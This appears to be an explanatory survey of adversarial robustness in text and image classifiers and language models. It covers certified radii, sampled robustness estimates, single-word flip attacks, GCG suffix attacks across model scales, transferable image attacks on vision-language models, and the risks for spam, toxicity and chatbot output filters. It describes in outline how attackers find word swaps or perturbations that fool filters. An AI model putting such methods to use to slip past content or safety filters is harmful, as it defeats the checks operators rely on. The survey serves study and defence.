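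A smoothing certificate can be loose even if the calculation is exact, so it needs different checks. The knapsack assumes the worst detector consistent with $p_A$, and the real one is probably far from that worst case. The molecule tests by Lee and colleagues showed how much a classifier's known structure can tighten the guarantee. For language models, the paper suggests measuring the smoothed output at several reference inputs, which would rule out many of the detectors that the knapsack currently has to include.

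The noise level and threshold also limit how large a certified radius can be. In the test with added text, the maximum for masking was 4 tokens at $\beta=0.1$, 7 at $\beta=0.25$ and 14 at $\beta=0.5$. The average certified radii were 3.87, 6.57 and 12.35, so a better detector could have raised them only slightly. For the original short requests, the averages were well below the maximum of 4. Reducing the sample from a million copies to 10,000 lowered the average masking radius from 1.64 to 1.39 across six configurations, which suggests that a larger sample would add little. Most of these requests become harmless after a few changes, which explains more of the shortfall than the sample size does.

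## What does a small robust region mean for a deployed model?

If a 20-word review has a robust radius of 0, at least one permitted single-word swap flips the prediction. With five substitutes per word, there are 100 possible swaps, of which perhaps 1 or perhaps 60 flip it. An attacker who can search needs only one. A writer who happens to pick a different synonym would often flip the prediction if 60 swaps do so, but almost never if only one does. Two classifiers with the same radius can therefore behave very differently in ordinary use, so interpreting the radius also requires knowing how common adversarial examples are.

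### Counting adversarial examples by sampling

Yang and colleagues measure how common they are by the share of permitted versions that the classifier still gets right:

$$PR(X)=\frac{|\{X'\in\Omega_r(X):F(X')=y^*\}|}{|\Omega_r(X)|}.$$

A value of 1 means that the classifier is robust up to $r$ changes. Long texts have too many versions to count, so Yang and colleagues draw $N$ of them uniformly at random and use the share classified correctly as an estimate, $\widehat{PR}$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, gives

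$$\Pr\big(|\widehat{PR}-PR|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}.$$

To keep the error below $\epsilon$ with probability above $1-\delta$, it is enough to take

$$N>\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.025$ and $\delta=0.005$, this is about 4,793 samples, and Yang and colleagues used 5,000. The number does not depend on the length of the text.

The tests covered 1,000 texts per dataset and let up to a quarter of the words in each text change. For BERT on long film reviews, the estimate was above 0.9 for 90.66% of the reviews. Yet the pseudo-dynamic-programming attack had succeeded against BERT on 89.9% of long film reviews, with an average of 4.5 word swaps. If the two samples are alike, at least 80% of the reviews have an adversarial example nearby even though BERT's prediction stays the same under most random changes. On short reviews, the estimate was above 0.9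 for 91% of texts with BERT and 79% with the smaller BiLSTM.

Most permitted versions of a text change nearly as many words as the budget allows. If every word has five substitutes, almost all permitted versions of a 215-word review change 52 or 53 words. BERT usually withstands about 50 random swaps, but four or five chosen by an attacker are usually enough to change its prediction.

Yang and colleagues suggest that people choose between synonyms roughly at random, with each equally likely. If so, an adversarial example is a text that someone could have written, and the model's mistake is an ordinary test error on a very rare wording. This would explain why BERT generalises well but is still easy to attack. However, writers prefer common words and choose words that go together, so their texts are not a uniform sample. We can also infer little from the result about typing errors or slang,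 because the substitution lists don't include them.

Sampling also can't show that a text is safe. Suppose a 20-word review has about 52 million versions with up to five swaps, and BERT classifies all 5,000 sampled versions correctly. At the same confidence level, up to about 0.1% of the versions, or about 55,000, could still be adversarial.

A high share also gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. At a share of 0.9, an attacker who submits 22 random versions has a 90% chance of getting at least one through, even without a search method.

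### Random noise and chosen changes in images

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found the same contrast in images. For three of their datasets, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and for ImageNet they used two existing networks. They ran a gradient attack on each image and recorded the L2 size of the smallest change that worked. Then they tried 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that size.

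The last three columns give the share of vulnerable test images for which at least one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error.

| Images | Vulnerable to the attack | Random, up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
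| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

An image counts if even one of 2,000 random changes causes a failure, so the failure rate per change is much lower than the share of images that count. *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, 2024) gives two examples. For an aeroplane, noise that changed pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 caused 4 errors in 2,000. For a cat, noise of up to 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white, caused 83.

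The reason is mostly geometric. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance $\epsilon$ from the image. A change crosses it only if the part of the change that points straight at the boundary is at least $\epsilon$ long. In $n$ dimensions, a random change of length $\delta$ typically has only about $\delta/\sqrt n$ in any one direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise five times as long as the attack moves the image only about $0.09\epsilon$ towards the boundary or away from it. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of crossing is at most

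$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\Big)^{n/2}.$$

At five times the attack's size, this is about $3\times10^{-28}$. At ten times, it is about $10^{-7}$, so 2,000 random changes should cause an error on at most about one image in 5,000. The real networks failed on 40% of the vulnerable images. Either their boundaries curve towards the images or the attack missed closer adversarial examples, so the formula explains the direction of the effect but does not predict a network's error rate.

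Adding noise during training barely reduced the networks' vulnerability to attack either, and it lowered their accuracy considerably. Sutton and colleagues also criticise certification methods that add noise, because finding even one misclassified copy can take exponentially many samples. This is a fair objection to using noise to find adversarial examples, but randomised smoothing doesn't depend on finding one, because its certificate covers the averaged classifier and not the original.

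Another of their theorems concerns whether an attacker can reuse the same change on different images. It assumes a flat boundary and two classes, each spread over a ball of radius 1. If a change pushes one image past the boundary by more than $\gamma$, it also changes the predicted class of a second random image from the same class with high probability. For uniformly spread classes, 3,072 dimensions and $\gamma=0.1$, that probability is at least 96%. Real classes are less regular, but the theorem suggests how an attacker could prepare one change in advance and apply it to many images.

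### How much a single word can do

*Single Word Change is All You Need* introduces two measures for text. The flip capability of a word, $\kappa(w)$, is the share of correctly classified texts whose prediction changes when $w$ replaces some word in them. The robustness of the classifier, $\rho$, is the share of all text–word pairs in which no position works. The two are related by

$$\rho=1-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}\kappa(w),$$

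where $V$ is the vocabulary, about 30,000 words.

For BERT, the researchers computed both measures exactly on two datasets, which took 197 hours on a GPU for news articles and 115 hours for film reviews. On news articles, 95% of words could each flip the classification of at least 6.5% of the texts, and the top 0.1% could each flip 38.7%. On film reviews, the corresponding figures were 12.4% and 49.4%. The value of $\rho$ was 90.9% for news articles and 83.8% for film reviews.

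The study found that each of a few words can flip up to about half of the texts. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025), an MIT News article about the study, instead reports that 0.1% of the words account for almost half of all the flips in some applications, which doesn't fit the study's own counts. The average word flips 16.2% of the film reviews, so 30 words out of 30,000 would cause only 0.6% of the flips even if each of them flipped every review.

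These two measures count word replacements even when they change the text's meaning. For example, replacing "superb" with almost anything removes the main evidence that a review is positive. The study's attack is a better guide to real vulnerability. At every position, it tries the 50 words most capable of flipping the classifier's prediction, and it keeps only fluent results that an automatic test rates as similar to the original. By changing a single word, it fooled BERT on 82.7% of news articles, 93.5% of film reviews and 92.1% of texts in a hate-speech dataset. People who checked a sample judged that the original label still applied to 87% of the altered news articles and 93% of the altered reviews.

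Those texts have a robust radius of 0 under the study's rules. Under the much stricter five-synonym lists of Yang and colleagues, no single-word swap changed BERT's prediction on 80% of short film reviews, so most of the vulnerability comes from allowing words that aren't listed synonyms.

The study's defence retrains the classifier on altered texts. On hate speech, this cut the share of text–word pairs that flip the prediction by nearly three quarters, from 28.6% to 7.5% on the test set. The attack's success rate fell much less, from 92.1% to 64.4%, because most texts still had at least one word the attack could use.

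### Does scale help?

Larger models classify better, so they might also be harder to fool. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested this on classifiers built from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (up to 14 billion). The main attack was GCG, which the study used to add ten tokens to the end of each text.

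Without safety training, the effect of model size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam. Accuracy would not have revealed these differences, since the smallest Pythia model scored at least 98% on unaltered spam data and the largest at least 99%.

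Size helped more when combined with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust, and they were often more robust to an unfamiliar kind of attack. But attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did, so attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled theirs. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually come out ahead, though this extrapolates beyond the model sizes they tested.

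Measurements on larger and more recent models give no sign that scale alone has solved the problem. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four sensitive classification tasks. Alterations planned systematically by a language model worked better than random ones and also fooled models not used in the attack.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested image attacks on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Small changes to a picture led these models to describe a different scene chosen by the attacker, with a success rate of up to 97%. The typical change to a pixel value was below about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. These are the attacker's best-case figures, measured at a fixed budget.

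A weakness in one component can also make a whole vision-language model vulnerable. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports an attack that targets only the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers for the language model. The attacker doesn't have to compute gradients through the language model, so using a larger one doesn't increase the computation the attack requires.

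### Why image classifiers have adversarial examples so close by

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold and define "confidently" as a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate the set's dimension with the participation ratio,

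$$d=\frac{(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples in direction $j$. Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a dimension of 2.

Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a dimension of about 10 by this measure. The set of images that an ordinary network classifies as "cat" has a dimension of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Almost all of these images look like noise to a person. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, gave similar results, and a caption of random letters matched as large a set of images as "a photo of a bedroom" did.

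If a set fills nearly every dimension, any image is likely to be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues calculate this distance for a toy case in which the set is an ellipsoid with a random centre and the starting image is random noise. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The toy model gets the trend right but leaves most of the closeness unexplained. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual attack budget for these images, 8 brightness steps per value, allows an L2 change of at most 1.74.

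The evidence from real networks is stronger. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with a set that had a lower dimension and was farther from random noise. Even in the most robust network, the set had a dimension of about 250. In the few classes where the dimension was lowest, some samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

But some of this correlation is built into the method. If an ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, the samples are still nearly pure noise, which fills every dimension. The dimension is then high partly because the distance is short. The correlation also doesn't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust, because adversarial training could change both.

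*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a result about untrained networks. If a convolutional network has random weights, one gradient step flips its prediction with probability at least 95%. The L2 length of the step is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values, provided most of those values aren't close to zero. This order is essentially the smallest possible.

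The proof has three ingredients, each of which holds with high probability:

- The network's output, whose sign decides the class, is at most $a$ in size.
- Its gradient at the input has length at least $C$.
- Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

The gradient's length therefore stays at or above $2C/3$ nearby. Following the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$ changes the output by at least $\frac{2C}{3}\cdot\frac{2a}{C}=\frac{4a}{3}$, which is more than $a$, so the output's sign flips. This argument follows the gradient continuously, and the full proof extends it to a single step.

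None of the three constants grows with the size of the image. A change of length 1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, alters each value by 0.0026, or about two thirds of a brightness step. The actual constant depends on the network's depth and activation function.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel expect that a similar proof would work for ReLU. The assumption of random weights is a larger restriction, because training could move the boundary closer to the inputs or further away. The theorem does show that close adversarial examples exist before training, so they don't require bad data or a flawed training procedure. Training has to remove them to make the network robust.

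Neither explanation covers word swaps, where the attacker can't take small steps in an arbitrary direction.

### Spam and toxicity filters

People trying to get past a spam or abuse filter can often see whether a message got through, and can try again. The nearest adversarial example matters most to them, and a small radius means that a small change can be enough to evade the filter. A spammer can use a larger change if the message stays usable, so the radius, if anything, understates the problem. The radius also doesn't distinguish spam that passes as legitimate from legitimate messages marked as spam. A spam filter's operator would want to know the radius for the first error, and could tolerate a smaller one for the second, which few people have a reason to cause.

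Companies also use text classifiers to check what their own chatbots write. Chandler describes a bank that wants to stop its chatbot from giving anything that counts as financial advice. The chatbot's replies aren't written to evade the filter unless a customer steers it, so how often the filter errs matters more than how close the nearest error is. A sampled measure like that of Yang and colleagues is therefore more useful. Even a low error rate can let many bad replies through. If a filter misses one in 1,000 bad replies and the chatbot produces a million bad replies, 1,000 reach customers.

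### Image recognition where mistakes are dangerous

The traffic-sign results of Sutton and colleagues show why a noise test isn't enough for a safety-critical system. The attack worked on 77% of the sign images. Testing each of those vulnerable images with 2,000 random changes, each up to twice the size of the attack, would have revealed no error on more than 99% of those images. Such a test gives reassurance about sensor noise but almost no information about the risk of sabotage.

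Fog and rain alter most of the image in a non-random way, and by far more than any usual attack budget. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) separates robustness against an adversary from robustness under natural variation in operating conditions. The usual test of robustness to weather is whether accuracy stays high in each kind of weather. A model can pass this test with a small L2 radius or fail it with a large one.

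The right distance also depends on where an attacker can act. Putting a sticker on a sign changes a few pixels a lot, which suits an L0 limit, while an attacker who can alter the image file can change every pixel slightly, which suits L-infinity. A certificate for one distance is little help against attacks that suit the other.

### Assistants without a fixed label

A general assistant writes free text, so its radius and any certificate for its answers depend on how a judge defines failure, as well as on the model. In a test of harmful requests, Howe and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and counted an attack as successful if the model had refused the original request but answered the altered one. A mistake by the judge therefore looks like a change in the model's robustness.

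Paul and colleagues define two distances for such models, given a way to decide whether the output for an altered prompt is a failure. One is the distance to the nearest failure, and the other is the largest distance at which some prompt still works and every closer prompt works too. If the nearest failure changes four words but another four-word change is harmless, both distances are 4. They measured how much a programming task's description can change before the model writes incorrect code. They tested old models, such as Codex and Llama 2, which were less robust on complex tasks and on topics like multi-threading.

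Robustness can also be measured without a judge. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) proposes $R_{stab}$, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after a small change to the input. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap. This needs no labels, but it doesn't track meaning closely. If the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is almost zero even though the most likely answer has flipped. If most of the probability moves from "yes" to "certainly", the divergence is large even though the meaning is almost the same.

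For discrete decisions, Maloyan uses the probability $R_{class}$ that the decision survives small changes, and proves that vulnerability to certain attacks is at most $1-R_{class}$. This bound can hold only if "survives" means surviving every such change. If $R_{class}$ were an average over random changes, BERT would be a counterexample, because it withstands most random swaps on reviews where a few chosen swaps fool it.

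### Do these small radii matter in practice?

One reason for doubt is that the altered text may no longer mean the same thing. Hauser and colleagues' criticism of synonym attacks shows that this is a serious problem, and some attacks make it worse by replacing the same word repeatedly, so that the meaning drifts. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) prevents this by fixing each word's list of substitutes in advance, from the original text. A neighbour in the embedding goes on the list only if it makes the surrounding passage at most about 148 times less likely under a language model. That makes the threat model clear, but a substitute can pass this test and still change the meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit many of the same sentences. A better reply is to have people check the results, as the single-word study did. Even if 13% of its successful news attacks are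 invalid, about 72% of the articles remain vulnerable to a one-word change.

Attackers may not need the weights of the model they want to fool, which most of them don't have. In the tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, the success rate was up to 93% even when the attacker sent no queries to the target model and worked only with openly available models. For text, the single-word study describes an insider who computes the most capable words and passes on the list, which anyone can then use. Hiding a model's weights and limiting queries still make an attack harder, so an operator has good reason to do both.

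The strongest objection is that a radius doesn't account for how likely an attack is. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of ordinary inputs wrong and 90% of attacked ones. If one input in 1,000 comes from an attacker, the overall error rate is 1.09%, and making the classifier more robust would barely lower it. If one in ten does, the error rate is 9.9%. A program that sorts film reviews for a research project is probably closer to the first case, and a spam filter to the second. The attack rate can also rise, because people attack more often once they learn that it works. And in a system where one error can kill someone, even the 0.09 percentage points that attacks add in the first case may be far too much.
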